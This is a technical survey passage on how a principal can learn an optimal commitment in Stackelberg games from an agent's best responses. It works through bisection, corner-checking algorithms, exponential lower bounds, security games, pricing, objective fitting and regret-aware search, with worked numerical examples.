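
```
p          0.4     0.7     0.55    0.475   0.5125  0.49375   0.503125
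response   Right   Left    Left    Right   Left    Right     Safe
```

Until a query lands in the region for Safe, the response is Right at one end of the range and Left at the other, so the range contains the whole region and cannot become narrower than 0.01. Seven halvings would shrink the interval from 0 to 1 below that width, so seven queries are always enough. For a region one millionth wide, bisection needs at most 20 queries, while random search needs about three million for a 95% chance of hitting it.

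This guarantee does not hold in a triangle. For example, the matching agent could have a fourth action, D, that always gives it utility 0.605. The boundaries between A, B and C meet at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where each of these actions gives utility 0.6. D is the best response only in a small triangle around that point, where x₁, 2x₂ and 6x₃ are all at most 0.605. D's advantage over the other actions is at most 0.005, as it was for Safe, but its region takes up only 1/14,400 of the commitment space.

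The two segments that revealed the boundary between A and B miss the small triangle, and the principal can find the other two boundaries using segments that also miss it. The principal would then have three regions that seem to fill the whole space. Every boundary it found would be correct, but it would have no sign that D exists.

### Checking the corners

The matching agent's three apparent regions share a corner at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The agent plays D if the principal queries that corner. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) builds a general method from this kind of check.

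The principal keeps two estimates of the best-response region for every agent action it has seen. The upper estimate is the overestimate of Letchford and colleagues. The lower estimate is the convex hull of the commitments at which the principal has seen that action, the smallest convex set that contains them. Best-response regions are convex, so the true region always lies between the two estimates.

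While two upper estimates overlap, the principal finds a new boundary with the procedure of Letchford and colleagues and shrinks the estimates. When no two overlap, it queries the corners of an upper estimate one by one. If the agent plays the expected action, the principal adds that corner to the lower estimate. If the agent plays a new action, the principal has discovered a new region and goes back to looking for boundaries. It stops when every upper estimate equals its lower estimate and together they fill the space.

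The region where A is a best response is convex, so if the agent plays A at every corner of A's upper estimate, A is a best response everywhere inside it, and no other action can have a region there. The principal therefore no longer needs to search at random for small regions. Finding the boundaries takes on the order of m n² L queries. Checking the corners takes one query each, or at most n · C(m + n, m) in total, where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. This number bounds the corners of one region because each corner is an intersection of some of the region's boundaries and the edges of the commitment space.

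Let L now be the number of bits in each of the agent's payoffs. The smallest region's share can then be as small as about 2⁻ᵐᴸ. Peng and colleagues point out that this makes the random search of Letchford and colleagues exponentially slow even with two principal actions, a case that bisection handles easily. The number of queries their own method needs grows only in proportion to L.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues list four assumptions behind this result:

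1. Each region is either empty or takes up a volume of at least 2⁻ⁿᴸ.
2. When the agent is indifferent, it breaks the tie in whichever way the method needs.
3. No m + 1 hyperplanes, counting both the boundaries between actions and the edges of the commitment space, meet at one point.
4. No two boundaries coincide.

Changing Safe's payoff in the worked game from 0.505 to exactly 0.5 breaks three of these at once. Safe's region shrinks to the single point p = 1/2, so it is nonempty but has no volume, and the boundaries between Left and Right, Left and Safe, and Right and Safe all coincide there. Payoff tables with round numbers produce such coincidences fairly often.

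The assumption about ties is harder to defend, and it already fails in the original worked game. Once the principal knows that the switching point is 1/2, its upper estimate for Left runs from 1/2 to 1. To confirm this estimate, it has to see the agent play Left at both ends. But at p = 1/2 the agent is indifferent and, under the standard convention, plays Right, so the principal will never see Left there, however often it repeats the query. Peng and colleagues assume that the principal can choose the agent's response when the agent is indifferent, which amounts to partial control over the agent it is trying to learn about.

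### Where the method breaks down

Even under all four assumptions, the method can fail. Bacchiocchi and colleagues found one kind of game in which a bisection ends at a point where the next step is impossible, and another in which a single bisection can take exponentially many queries.

The impossible step can arise, for example, when the agent's actions A, B and C give it utilities x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and 2x₂ + 2x₃. The principal begins with a random query at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), where the agent plays C. It then queries the corner (1, 0, 0), where A and B tie at 1, and records the response as A. Its lower estimate for A now contains only this corner. To find a boundary between A and C, the principal draws a random point from the overlap of the upper estimates for A and C, say (0.8, 0.05, 0.15). The agent plays B there, so the principal bisects the segment from this point to the corner.

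The agent plays B at every point along that segment, and B is still tied for best at the corner. The bisection therefore runs to the corner and returns it as a boundary point. The next step is to draw a small triangle around that point, but part of any triangle around (1, 0, 0) lies outside the commitment space. The principal would have to play an action with a probability above 1 or below 0, so the principal cannot continue.

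The other failure concerns the number of digits in a commitment. Now let A, B and C pay the agent x₂, x₁ and x₃, so that the three regions meet at the centre of the triangle, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the principal's random starting point is very close to the centre, at (1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε, 1/3), where the agent plays A. The principal bisects the segment from there to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), where the agent plays B. Almost the whole segment belongs to B. The agent plays A and then C only on a small initial stretch, which makes up about 10ε of the segment's length. To find where A ends, the principal has to halve the segment until a query lands on that stretch:

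| ε | Halvings needed to reach the stretch |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7 |
| 0.000001 | 17 |
| 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ | about 1,020 |

Peng and colleagues count about L queries per bisection, where L is the number of bits in the agent's payoffs. But the number of queries also depends on how many bits the principal's commitments have, and a commitment drawn at random from a continuous distribution can have any number of bits. If ε is 2^(−2ᴸ), the bisection takes about 2ᴸ queries.

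A uniform random draw lands within a millionth of the centre roughly once in a trillion attempts, so a principal is very unlikely to encounter the case in the last row of the table, or even the one in the second. The example mostly reveals a gap in the proof. The gap still needs closing because the method relies on finding boundaries exactly, and a finite number of queries can identify a point exactly only if the principal knows an upper bound on the number of bits needed to represent it.

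The procedure of Letchford and colleagues has a related flaw. It picks the point in the overlap of two estimates by solving a linear program, which in the same game might return the centre of the triangle. However small a triangle the principal makes around the centre, its corners lie in three regions, so the principal cannot sort them into two sides of one boundary. Trying again gives the same result because the choice of point is deterministic.

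### Closing one action at a time

The algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues drops all four assumptions and avoids these failures. It also searches for boundaries, but it works on a single agent action until it has that action's whole region, and only then moves on. They call an action closed once the principal has found all the boundaries of its region. The principal proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a random commitment from the part of the space that no closed region covers, and queries it. Suppose the agent plays A.
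2. It takes the whole commitment space as its upper estimate for A.
3. It picks a corner of the upper estimate and queries a commitment very close to that corner, on the line from the corner to the random commitment of step 1.
4. If the agent plays A, the corner passes. If the agent plays something else, the principal finds a boundary that it was missing, cuts the upper estimate along it, and checks the corners of the new estimate from the start.
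5. When every corner has passed, the upper estimate is A's true region, and the principal closes A.
6. It returns to step 1 until the closed regions cover the whole space. Then it compares its payoffs at all their corners and commits to the best one.

In the worked game with only Left and Right, suppose the random commitment is p = 0.8, where the agent plays Left. The upper estimate for Left is the whole interval. Near p = 1 the agent plays Left, so that corner passes. Near p = 0 it plays Right, so the principal bisects, finds the boundary at 1/2, and cuts the estimate to the range from 1/2 to 1. It then checks the corner at 1/2 by querying a commitment slightly above it, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent breaks the tie at 1/2. The agent strictly prefers Left at that commitment and plays it, so the principal closes Left.

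A response near the corner tells the principal about the corner itself only if the two are close enough. If the agent really switched at 0.5005, a query at 0.501 would return Left, and the principal would wrongly accept 1/2 as a corner of Left's region. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show how close is close enough. Boundaries and corners are built from numbers with a limited number of bits, so a corner that lies outside a region cannot be arbitrarily close to it. Let B be the number of bits in each coordinate of the corner and of the interior commitment. The query must lie within a fraction

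```
2^(−m(B + 4L) − 1)
```

of the way from the corner to the interior commitment. With two principal actions and four bits for each number, this is 2⁻⁴¹, or about one part in two trillion. The agent's gain from the better action at such a query can be just as small. The guarantee therefore rests heavily on the assumption that the agent is exact. A real person or firm would not notice the difference.

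To find a boundary, the principal again starts by bisecting to get one point on it. It stops when the remaining segment is so short that only one point with the permitted number of bits can lie on the boundary there, and it calculates that point exactly, as with the fractions in the worked game. To find more points on the same boundary, it takes short steps from the known point towards random points on each edge of the commitment space, rather than drawing a small random simplex. It pairs every step with an equal step in the opposite direction. If a step doesn't run along the boundary, the two steps lead to different sides of it, so the principal always gets commitments on both sides and can bisect between them.

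The random commitments come from a finite grid, which limits the number of their bits. A grid point might happen to lie exactly on some hyperplane where the procedure would fail, which has probability zero for a draw from a continuous distribution. If the principal wants the probability of landing on any given hyperplane to be at most δ, its commitments need up to

```
40 m³ L + 2 log₂(1/δ)
```

bits. A finer grid makes failure less likely, but adds bits and so makes every bisection longer. Fortunately the trade is a cheap one, since halving δ adds only two bits. The first part of the formula costs much more. With three principal actions and four-bit payoffs it is already 4,320 bits, which is enough to write down a number with 1,300 decimal digits.

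The algorithm can ignore regions without volume, such as the region for Safe when it pays exactly 0.5, because some optimal commitment always lies at a corner of a region that has volume. But the agent may not play that region's action at the corner. If Safe earns the principal 10, the best commitment is p = 1/2, which is a corner of the regions for both Left and Right. The agent is indifferent among all three actions there and plays Safe because the principal prefers it. So in the last step, the principal has to use the agent's actual response at each corner.

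### How many queries it takes

With a probability of at least 1 − ζ, the algorithm finds an optimal commitment. The number of queries, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is at most

```
n² · [ m⁷ · L · log(1/ζ)  +  C(m + n, m) ]

m   number of principal actions
n   number of agent actions
L   number of bits needed to write any one of the agent's payoffs
ζ   probability that the algorithm fails
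C(m + n, m)   number of ways to choose m items from m + n
```

The m⁷ term accounts for the search for boundaries. It depends on the logarithm of 1/ζ, so reducing the probability of failure ζ from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. The binomial term accounts for the corners.

| m | n | m⁷ | C(m + n, m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,187 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 128 | 231 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.28 billion | 231 |
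| 10 | 10 | 10 million | 184,756 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.28 billion | 138 billion |

If either player's number of actions is fixed, the bound grows only polynomially in the other's. If both numbers grow together, the binomial term C(m + n, m) grows exponentially, roughly quadrupling each time both players gain an action. With equal numbers of actions, though, this term does not overtake m⁷ until each player has about 16 actions, and the factor L · log(1/ζ) raises this threshold further.

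These figures don't predict how many queries a principal would actually use. In the worked game, bisection finds the exact boundary in about ten queries, while the bound is far higher even before counting its hidden constants. The factor m⁷ comes from adding up worst cases, in which every commitment has as many bits as possible. Nothing suggests that a principal needs anything close to m⁷ queries, and a better analysis might well lower the exponent, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the exponential term.

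### Why no method can avoid the corners

Peng and colleagues prove that, for any method, some game with m principal actions requires a number of queries exponential in m. Their construction hides one valuable region at one of many corners. A slightly simplified version works as follows.

Let m be even. The agent has m + 2 actions:

- For each principal action i there is a matching action, which pays the agent 1 if the principal plays i and −2/(m − 2) if it plays anything else. Its expected payoff is positive exactly when xᵢ is above 2/m.
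- A default action always pays 0.
- A hidden action depends on a set S that contains half of the principal's actions. It pays the agent 1/N² if the principal plays an action in S and −1/N otherwise, where N is a very large number.

The principal earns a large amount, such as 1,000, if the agent plays the hidden action, and 1 otherwise. The principal knows everything about the game except S, and doesn't know whether the hidden action is ever a best response.

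The hidden action beats the default action only if almost all of the probability is on actions in S. It also has to beat the matching actions, so no single probability can be noticeably above 2/m. Since S has m/2 members, a commitment can meet both conditions only by spreading the probability almost evenly over S.

With four principal actions, the commitment space is a tetrahedron. The agent's best response is a matching action when any probability exceeds 1/2, which cuts off the tetrahedron's four corners and leaves an octahedron where the default action is best. The octahedron has six corners, one for each pair of principal actions, such as (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). If S contains the principal's first two actions and N is 100, the hidden action's region is a small one at (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), where x₃ + x₄ is below 0.01.

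A query outside that sliver gets the same response whatever S is, because the payoffs of all the other actions don't depend on S. The slivers for different sets do not overlap, so a query can rule out at most one set. A principal that has checked five corners and found nothing still can't tell whether the hidden action is at the sixth. In general, it must check one corner for every way of choosing half of its actions:

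| Principal actions | Corners to check |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 252 |
| 20 | 184,756 |
| 40 | 138 billion |

Checking the corners in random order does not help much, since the principal must still expect to check about half of them before finding the right one. Settling for an approximately optimal commitment does not help either, because commitments inside the sliver earn about 1,000 and all others earn 1. Faster computers would not help, because the principal lacks information that only the agent can supply. If the principal knew the agent's payoffs, it could solve the same game with m + 2 small linear programs.

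This is a worst-case result, and it requires both players to have many actions. If the agent had only a few, there would be too few boundaries to create so many corners. The construction is also delicate, because at N = 100 the agent prefers the hidden action to the default action by at most 0.0001, so even a slightly careless agent would often miss it. This gives some support to Letchford and colleagues' decision to ignore small regions. But if the agent responds exactly, a tiny region is worth just as much to the principal as a large one.

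With additional knowledge, the principal can avoid needing exponentially many queries. In security games, for example, the principal can tell from the structure of the payoffs which corner to check. Peng and colleagues also suggest using other data, such as a noisy estimate of the agent's payoffs. In the construction above, even a rough idea of which principal actions make the hidden action attractive would rule out most of the candidates for S.

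Another approach is to settle for an approximate answer. Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío (2018), in *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries*, require the learner only to name, for any point in the space, an action whose region comes within a distance r of that point. If either player has a fixed number of actions, the number of queries grows polynomially in the other player's number of actions and in log(1/r). The learner may miss a region that is small enough, since another region will always be close by. But nearby commitments can give the principal very different payoffs, because its payoff can drop sharply at a boundary between regions. The principal would have to keep a safe distance from every estimated boundary, and it could still miss a small region with a high payoff.

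### Work from 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, the bound from Bacchiocchi and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) appears to be the best for general games without extra assumptions. Recent work mostly builds on their method or changes the goal. Bollini and colleagues adapt the search for regions to agents whose type changes from round to round. They confine the search to commitments that could still be close to optimal, because every query elsewhere reduces the principal's payoff. They accept the exponential dependence on m as unavoidable, and their guarantees are polynomial only when m is fixed.

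*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) likewise notes that a principal that sees only best responses needs additional assumptions to learn the optimum. The principal can instead look for a commitment that is good compared with its neighbours. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* describes an algorithm that does this against agents that are also learning. The principal changes its play in small steps and explores only adjacent best-response regions. Under certain geometric assumptions, the algorithm's complexity is polynomial in the size of the game for any fixed accuracy, but exponential in the inverse of the accuracy.

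A principal that accepts a local optimum, such as p = 1 in the worked game, does not have to search the whole space, but its payoff may be far below the Stackelberg value.

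## Agents whose utility has a known form

The exponential lower bound of Peng and colleagues applies to an agent whose payoff table can contain any payoffs, including those that make an action attractive only near one corner among billions. Many agents' payoffs are less arbitrary. For example, a smuggler prefers unguarded routes to guarded ones, and a shopper buys less of a good when its price rises. A principal that knows the form of the agent's utility but not the numbers in it can rule out most payoff tables before its first query.

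### Attackers and targets

In a security game, the principal assigns guards to n targets and the agent attacks one of them. The payoffs depend only on which target the agent attacks and on that target's coverage, which is the probability that a guard is protecting it. As the coverage rises, the agent's payoff from attacking the target falls linearly and the principal's rises linearly.

Suppose the principal has 20 guards, and each can protect one of two targets that no other guard can protect. There are then 40 targets and 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to place the guards. A general payoff table for the attacker would have about 42 million entries, one for each combination of placement and target. With the known form, 80 numbers are enough, because the attacker's payoff depends only on which target it attacks and whether that target is guarded.

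The method of Letchford and colleagues searches the space of probability distributions over all million placements. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) instead searches the space of coverages, which has one dimension per target. This is sufficient because the attacker responds in the same way to any two commitments with the same coverages. The coverages at which it attacks a given target also form a convex set, as best-response regions do in general.

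Within one such region, the principal wants to maximize its own payoff, a linear function that it knows, over a set whose boundaries it doesn't know. It can test whether a point belongs to the set by committing to the coverages it represents and seeing which target the agent attacks. An earlier algorithm by Kalai and Vempala solves such problems with about n^4.5 tests if it starts from a point safely inside the set. The principal therefore needs a starting point in every region that matters, including regions it has not yet discovered.

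Blum and colleagues find these regions by making unseen targets as tempting as possible. The principal keeps a list of the targets it has seen the agent attack and looks for the best commitment assuming the agent will attack only those, leaving all other targets almost unguarded. If the agent attacks an unlisted target, the principal adds it to the list and starts again. If the agent attacks a listed target even under the best such commitment, the principal can ignore the unseen targets. They are already about as tempting as they can be, so the principal could draw an attack to one of them only by guarding the listed targets more heavily. If it had enough guards for that, it would have done so already, because it earns more when the attacked target is better guarded.

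Blum and colleagues illustrate the regions with a game in which one guard protects one of two targets. The agent gets 0.5 from attacking target 1 or 1 from attacking target 2 if the target is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. The principal loses whatever the agent gains. When both targets have almost no coverage, the agent attacks target 2, so the principal starts to move its guard there. Once the coverage of target 2 passes 1/2, the agent attacks target 1 instead, and the principal has discovered both regions. The best commitment covers target 1 with probability 1/3 and target 2 with probability 2/3, which gives the agent an expected payoff of 1/3 from attacking either target.

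The point at which the agent first attacks a new target may lie on the edge of that target's region. To move inside, the principal slightly lowers the coverage of the new target and raises that of the others. This requires some spare guarding capacity, so the algorithm starts with a slightly shrunken set of commitments and enlarges it a little each time it discovers a new target. The argument about unseen targets also requires the exact optimum within the shrunken set. The principal finds it by rounding to fractions with limited denominators, much as in the bisection of the worked game.

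The total number of queries is of the order of

```
n^6.5 · [ log(n/(εδ)) + L ]

n   number of targets
ε   how far the result may fall short of the optimum
δ   probability that the algorithm fails
L   number of bits needed to write the payoffs
```

Each optimization takes about n^4.5 queries, the principal runs up to n of them per list, and the list grows at most n times, which gives the exponent 6.5. The bound is polynomial but large, since n^6.5 is about 26 billion for 40 targets. In the example with two targets per guard, n^6.5 is smaller than the corresponding factor m·n² in the bound of Letchford and colleagues only when there are more than about 50 targets, although their method also has to find small regions by random search.

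The guarantee assumes that every region is either empty or contains a ball of radius 2⁻ᴸ. Without a minimum size, the attacker might choose the one harmless target only at a single combination of coverages, and no search could be sure of getting near it. Blum and colleagues also assume the attacker breaks ties in the principal's favour. Their method reduces the number of queries but not the computing time, because finding the best commitment is NP-hard in security games even when the principal knows the attacker's payoffs.

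The attacker also has to keep attacking while the principal learns. Blum and colleagues concede that this assumption may be questionable for terrorists and suggest smugglers as a better case. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) describes the agent in this kind of work as naïve, because it does not realize that the principal is learning. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker who knows the principal is learning can easily mislead such algorithms.

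### Buyers and prices

A retailer that sets prices is also a principal, and its buyer is the agent. *Watch and Learn*, by Roth, Ullman and Wu, studies a retailer that sells d goods to one buyer. At prices p, the buyer purchases the bundle x that maximizes v(x) − p·x, its value for the bundle minus what it pays. The buyer chooses quantities, so its responses vary continuously instead of jumping between a few actions. The retailer sees the purchase and its own profit, but doesn't know v or have a formula for its production costs.

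With one good, suppose the buyer values x units at √x and each unit costs 1 to produce. The retailer's profit can be written in terms of the price or in terms of the quantity:

```
At price p, the buyer purchases 1/(4p²) units.
    profit = 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²)

To sell x units, the retailer charges 1/(2√x).
    profit = √x/2 − x
```

The first function is not concave, since it bends upwards at prices above 3, so standard methods for maximizing concave functions are not guaranteed to find the best price. With a single good, the retailer would find it anyway because the function has only one peak, but with many goods the search is much harder. The second function is concave, with its maximum at x = 1/16. The retailer sells this quantity at a price of 2 for a profit of 1/16.

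The retailer would therefore like to search over quantities, but it can only set prices. Roth and colleagues solve this with two nested procedures. The inner one finds prices that make the buyer purchase a chosen target bundle. If the buyer purchases more of a good than the target, the retailer raises that good's price, and if the buyer purchases less, the retailer lowers it. The change in price is proportional to the gap. With a target of 1/16 = 0.0625, a starting price of 1 and a price change of 8 times the gap, the search goes as follows:

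| Price | Purchase | Purchase minus target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.250 | +0.188 |
| 2.50 | 0.040 | −0.023 |
| 2.32 | 0.046 | −0.016 |
| 2.19 | 0.052 | −0.010 |
| 2.11 | 0.056 | −0.006 |

(The actual algorithm starts from prices of zero, uses a step size that depends on the required accuracy, and returns the average of all the prices it tried.)

This works because the price changes are steps of gradient descent on a convex function. For a target x̂, let g(p) be the largest value of v(x) − p·(x − x̂) over all bundles x. The prices that minimize g make the buyer purchase x̂. The retailer cannot compute g without knowing v, but it can observe what the buyer purchases at p, and the gradient of g at p is x̂ minus that purchase. The retailer can therefore use each purchase to determine which way to move all d prices and how far.

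The outer procedure searches over target bundles. For each target, it calls the inner procedure, observes the resulting profit, and passes the profit to an existing algorithm that maximizes a concave function using slightly inaccurate values of that function. That algorithm needs about d^4.5 values, up to logarithmic factors.

Profit is concave in the bundle if v is also homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all quantities by s multiplies the buyer's value by sᵏ, for some fixed k. To sell bundle x, the retailer charges the buyer's marginal value for each good. By Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the revenue is k·v(x), so profit is k·v(x) minus the production cost. This is concave if v is concave and the cost is convex. In the example, k is 1/2, so the revenue is √x/2.

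The buyer's valuation must also be differentiable, non-decreasing and strongly concave. Strong concavity means that the buyer's utility falls at least quadratically with distance from its best bundle, so nearly right prices lead to a nearly right purchase. Two standard families in economics, Cobb-Douglas and constant-elasticity-of-substitution functions, satisfy all these conditions. Roth and colleagues call homogeneity the more restrictive assumption.

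The retailer must observe a number of purchases polynomial in d and 1/α to earn a profit within α of the maximum. In a more general version, the agent's utility is any strongly concave function of its action, minus p·x, and the principal's payoff is concave in the agent's action. The bound is then about d^9.5/α⁴, so halving the permitted loss multiplies it by 16. If the agent responds exactly, a variant of the method needs a number of observations that grows only polylogarithmically with 1/α.

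The general version also covers road tolls. A city sets a toll on each road and observes the resulting traffic, without knowing how travel times depend on congestion. The drivers together behave like one agent that minimizes a single function, so the city can find tolls that produce a target traffic flow and then search for the flow with the lowest total travel time.

The retailer learns the buyer's marginal values only at the bundles it has tried, and never learns all of v. It can learn these values because the price that induces a purchase equals the marginal value there, unless the purchase is at the limit of what the buyer can choose.

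### Fitting an objective to past responses

In many operations problems, the agent solves an optimization problem whose constraints the principal knows. *Learning the Follower's Objective Function in Sequential Bilevel Games* (Molan, Schmidt and Thürauf, 2023) assumes that the agent's objective is a quadratic function with some unknown coefficients. The principal plays the game repeatedly and uses the agent's responses to estimate these coefficients.

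Their first method looks for coefficients under which every past response was optimal. Suppose a buyer values y units of a good at c·y − q·y², where c and q are unknown. At a price of 0.2 it buys 0.6 units, and at a price of 0.5 it buys 0.3. If it buys a positive amount and no limit binds, its marginal value c − 2qy must equal the price, so

```
c − 1.2q = 0.2
c − 0.6q = 0.5        which gives q = 0.5 and c = 0.8
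```

If the buyer had bought nothing at a price of 0.9, the principal would have learned only that c is at most 0.9. The general method is to write down such optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) for every past round and find the coefficients that violate them least. If the agent has a concave quadratic objective, at least one set of coefficients satisfies all the conditions. More than one set may do so, and a perfect fit to past rounds therefore does not guarantee good predictions.

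The second method updates its estimate of the coefficients after every round. It uses the current estimate to predict the agent's response, then compares the prediction with the actual response. If the prediction contains too much of an item, the method reduces that item's coefficient, and if too little, it increases it. With N unknown coefficients and T rounds, the average gap in objective value between the predicted and actual responses is at most 2K·√(ln N / T), where K bounds how far apart two possible responses can be. For 200 coefficients and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.15K, and four times as many rounds would halve it. The guarantee covers only objective values, so the coefficients may still be wrong. The method also requires knowing in advance which coefficients are negative.

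Molan and colleagues test both methods on two simulated games of 1,000 rounds. In the first game, the principal blocks some of 100 items, wholly or partly, and the agent packs a knapsack with what remains. The agent wants the knapsack's value to be high, while the principal wants it to be low. The first method fitted all 200 coefficients to the first 100 rounds, then predicted most of the remaining 900 responses with small errors. Larger errors occurred in clusters, for example around round 300, evidently because the first 100 rounds did not contain all the necessary information. Molan and colleagues suggest that the principal refit the coefficients when its predictions start to fail. The second method's average error fell over time, and it predicted responses better than it recovered coefficients.

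In the second game, the principal sets prices for 78 foods, using data from George Stigler's 1945 study of low-cost diets, and the agent buys foods that meet its nutritional requirements. The first method recovered most coefficients well, but not those for foods that the agent rarely or never bought, as happened with the buyer who buys nothing at 0.9. Because the agent hardly bought these foods, the errors had little effect on the predictions, which were very good after 100 rounds. The second method converged more slowly than in the knapsack game.

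These results are encouraging, but Molan and colleagues use only one instance of each game, and the simulated agent's objective really is quadratic. They also sample the principal's decisions in advance, so the experiments measure how well the principal predicts responses, not how much it would earn by acting on its predictions. A principal that acted on them might keep setting high prices for foods it wrongly believed to be unpopular, and never discover the mistake. Molan and colleagues propose as future work that the principal make some deliberately suboptimal decisions early on to learn more about the agent.

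### Learning the response without the utility

The principal can also learn the response map directly, without learning the utility function. *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that similar actions by the principal lead to similar responses. It expresses this with a known kernel function, which measures how similar two situations are, and with a known limit on how sharply the response can vary.

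The principal uses past rounds to estimate the response to each of its actions, with a range around each estimate that is narrow near actions it has tried and wide elsewhere. It then chooses the action that would give it the highest payoff if the response were the most favourable one in its range. Either the payoff is high, or the principal learns that the range was too optimistic. Against a single unchanging agent, the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for common kernels, so the average loss per round goes to zero. The method also works when the observed responses are noisy.

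In a simulated wildlife park with 25 cells, rangers used this method to choose among 525 patrol strategies while poachers responded to each patrol. They found the best strategy after about 60 rounds. They did better than rangers who estimated the poachers' behaviour beforehand from 1,000 random data points, presumably because the method mostly tests patrols that might be optimal.

The method suits cases where the response combines the behaviour of many people. In another experiment, a traffic operator learns how average congestion depends on its routing plan and demand, without modelling any driver's preferences. But the principal learns nothing about responses to changes outside its model, such as a new road. With a utility function, it could add the new option to the agent's problem and solve it again to predict the response.

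Smoothness is a strong assumption for the games in the earlier sections. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions force the agent's best response to be smooth. In the worked game, the agent switches from Right to Left at p = 1/2, a jump that no continuous function can represent. A smooth estimate would replace the jump with a gradual change around p = 1/2, which is where the best commitment lies.

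### When the assumed form is wrong

Small errors in the assumed form may do little harm. Suppose a buyer's true utility never differs by more than ζ/2 from some function of the form that Roth and colleagues assume. Then the buyer's choice is within ζ of optimal under that function. Their general algorithm still works with such approximate responses, but it can no longer guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times d·√ζ, however many queries it makes. Because of the square root, ζ has to be 100 times smaller to make this limit 10 times smaller.

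Larger errors can make the search fail altogether. Suppose a buyer can buy at most three units of a good, and its marginal value is 9 at one unit, 4.1 at 1.2 units, and 4 at three units. Its valuation is concave but not homogeneous. If production is free, the retailer earns 9 by selling one unit, about 4.9 by selling 1.2 units, and 12 by selling three. A search that assumes a single peak could stop at one unit, and the retailer would lose a quarter of the possible profit.

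In a security game, the attacker's utility may depend on more than the coverage of the target it attacks. Suppose the attacker would attack a warehouse only if the road beside the warehouse were unguarded, because the attacker needs the road to escape. Leaving the warehouse unguarded is then not enough to make it as tempting as possible. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues could finish before any attack on the warehouse occurs, and so miss a better commitment.

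A principal can partly check the assumed form of the agent's objective by fitting it to past responses. If no coefficients make all the responses optimal, either the form is wrong or the agent makes mistakes. Refitting after a bad prediction helps if the principal had too little data, but not if the true objective lies outside the assumed family. A more flexible family is less likely to exclude the true objective, but the principal needs more data to identify that objective within it.

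Some wrong assumptions never produce a bad prediction. Suppose the principal in the worked game assumes that the agent gains as much from Left under Up as from Right under Down. The switching point must then be 1/2, and the principal commits to p = 1/2 without any queries. If the agent switches at 1/4, it plays Left in the first round and the principal discovers its mistake. If the agent switches at 3/4, it plays Right in every round, as the principal expects, and the principal loses 0.25 per round without noticing. The principal could test its assumption by committing to p = 0.51 once. If the assumption is right, it loses 1.99 in that round, about as much as it would lose in eight rounds at 1/2 against an agent that switches at 3/4.

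## Learning while playing, and agents who change from round to round

Every query takes up a round of the game, and the principal has to accept whatever payoff that round brings. Stackelberg regret is the gap between T times the Stackelberg value and what the principal earns over T rounds. It includes both the rounds in which the principal experiments and the later rounds in which it plays the commitment it believes is best, so a principal can do badly by experimenting carelessly or by stopping too early.

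Suppose the agent in the worked game switches from Right to Left at an unknown point s. The best commitment is p = s, which earns 2 + s per round. Any other commitment loses

```
p below s:    (2 + s) − (2 + p)  =  s − p
p above s:    (2 + s) − p        =  2 − (p − s)
```

With s = 1/2, a query at 0.49 costs 0.01 and a query at 0.51 costs 1.99.

### Searching without overshooting too often

Bisection ignores how much more the principal loses by overshooting than by undershooting. Suppose the game lasts a million rounds. The principal halves the range until it is less than a millionth wide, so that playing the lower end for the rest of the game loses at most 1 in total. This takes 20 queries. In the worked game, the principal loses nothing on the first query, at 1/2, but the other 19 all overshoot, and it loses 37.5 on them in total. Stopping after ten queries would not help in general, because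 the range would still be 1/1,024 wide and the principal could lose up to 977 over the remaining rounds. In a game of T rounds, bisection needs about log₂ T queries, and the principal can lose up to 2 on each, so its regret is of order log T.

If the loss from overshooting s were only the distance from s, as it is for undershooting, bisection would lose at most 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, or at most 2 in total. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) describes a search whose first phase has losses of this kind, so ordinary bisection is good enough there. In the second phase, a price that all buyers reject can lose up to 1.12, and the algorithm switches to a more cautious method.

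That method comes from Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton's 2003 paper *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*. They study a seller who offers a good at a fixed price to one buyer after another. If all buyers value the good equally, the seller's problem is similar to the principal's. A price slightly below the buyers' value loses the seller only the difference, while a price slightly above it loses the whole sale.

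In the worked game, the cautious search goes as follows:

1. The principal queries p = 1/2, which leaves a range of width 1/2.
2. If the range has width Δ, the principal climbs from its lower end in steps of Δ².
3. When the agent plays Left, the principal goes back to the last commitment at which it played Right. The range is now one step wide, and the principal repeats the climb with smaller steps.
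4. Once the range is narrower than 1/T, the principal plays its lower end for the rest of the game.

With s = 1/2 and a million rounds, the search overshoots five times:

| Width of range | Step | Query | Response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | Right | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | Left | 1.75 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.5625 | Left | 1.94 |
| 1/16 | 1/256 | 0.5039 | Left | 2.00 |
| 1/256 | 1/65,536 | 0.500015 | Left | 2.00 |
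| 1/65,536 | 2⁻³² | just above 0.5 | Left | 2.00 |

The total loss is 9.7, about a quarter of bisection's. Every climb in this example ends at its first step, because s is at the bottom of the range each time. If s were 0.74, the principal would climb from 0.5 through 0.5625, 0.625 and 0.6875, and the agent would play Right at all three. The principal would lose only 0.345 in total on these three queries.

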